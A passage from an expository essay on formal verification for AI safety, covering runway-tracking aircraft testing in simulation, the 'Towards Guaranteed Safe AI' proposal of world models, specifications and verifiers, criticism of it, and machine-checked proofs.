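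Their specification applies to the whole car, of which the learned vision system is one component. The car must, for example, keep a minimum distance from obstacles, so the specification doesn't need to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. They suggest working out which assumptions about the surroundings would be enough to keep the car safe, choosing ones that its sensors can check, and monitoring them while it drives.

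Seshia and others tried part of this with Boeing in 2020 on an experimental aircraft that used a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. They described a range of conditions in a formal language and searched them in a flight simulator. The search found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway, and retraining removed several of these failures. Smith's complaint about simulation still applies, because the search can find only what the simulator can produce. In separate work on a self-driving car, Seshia's group therefore repeated selected simulated tests on a real track and measured some of the gap between the model and the world.

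*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, including Seshia, extends the idea to AI in general. It calls for a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The paper accepts Smith's point by making the proof relative to the model. It ranks world models by how trustworthy they are, with learned black boxes near the bottom and models proved consistent with physical laws near the top. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a related programme designed by Dalrymple.

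Andrew Dickson replied the same year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that such proofs could at best cover rough approximations of the physical world over short periods, that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. These objections are strong against a guarantee for an AI system that acts freely in society, but weaker for a runway or a factory, where people can limit what enters and compare the model with measurements. An explicit world model also gives critics something specific to dispute, which the i.i.d. assumption does not.

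Proofs have become much less of an obstacle. As Kim and Kang describe, a language model can now propose a proof and a program such as Lean can check it, so a wrong proposal does no harm. They explain that this does not extend to claims about the world, because no program can check a proposed probability against the truth. As proofs become easier, more of the remaining difficulty therefore lies in the world model. If developers learn that model from data, as Dalrymple and colleagues allow, any statistical guarantee of its accuracy again depends on how the examples relate to the cases it must describe.
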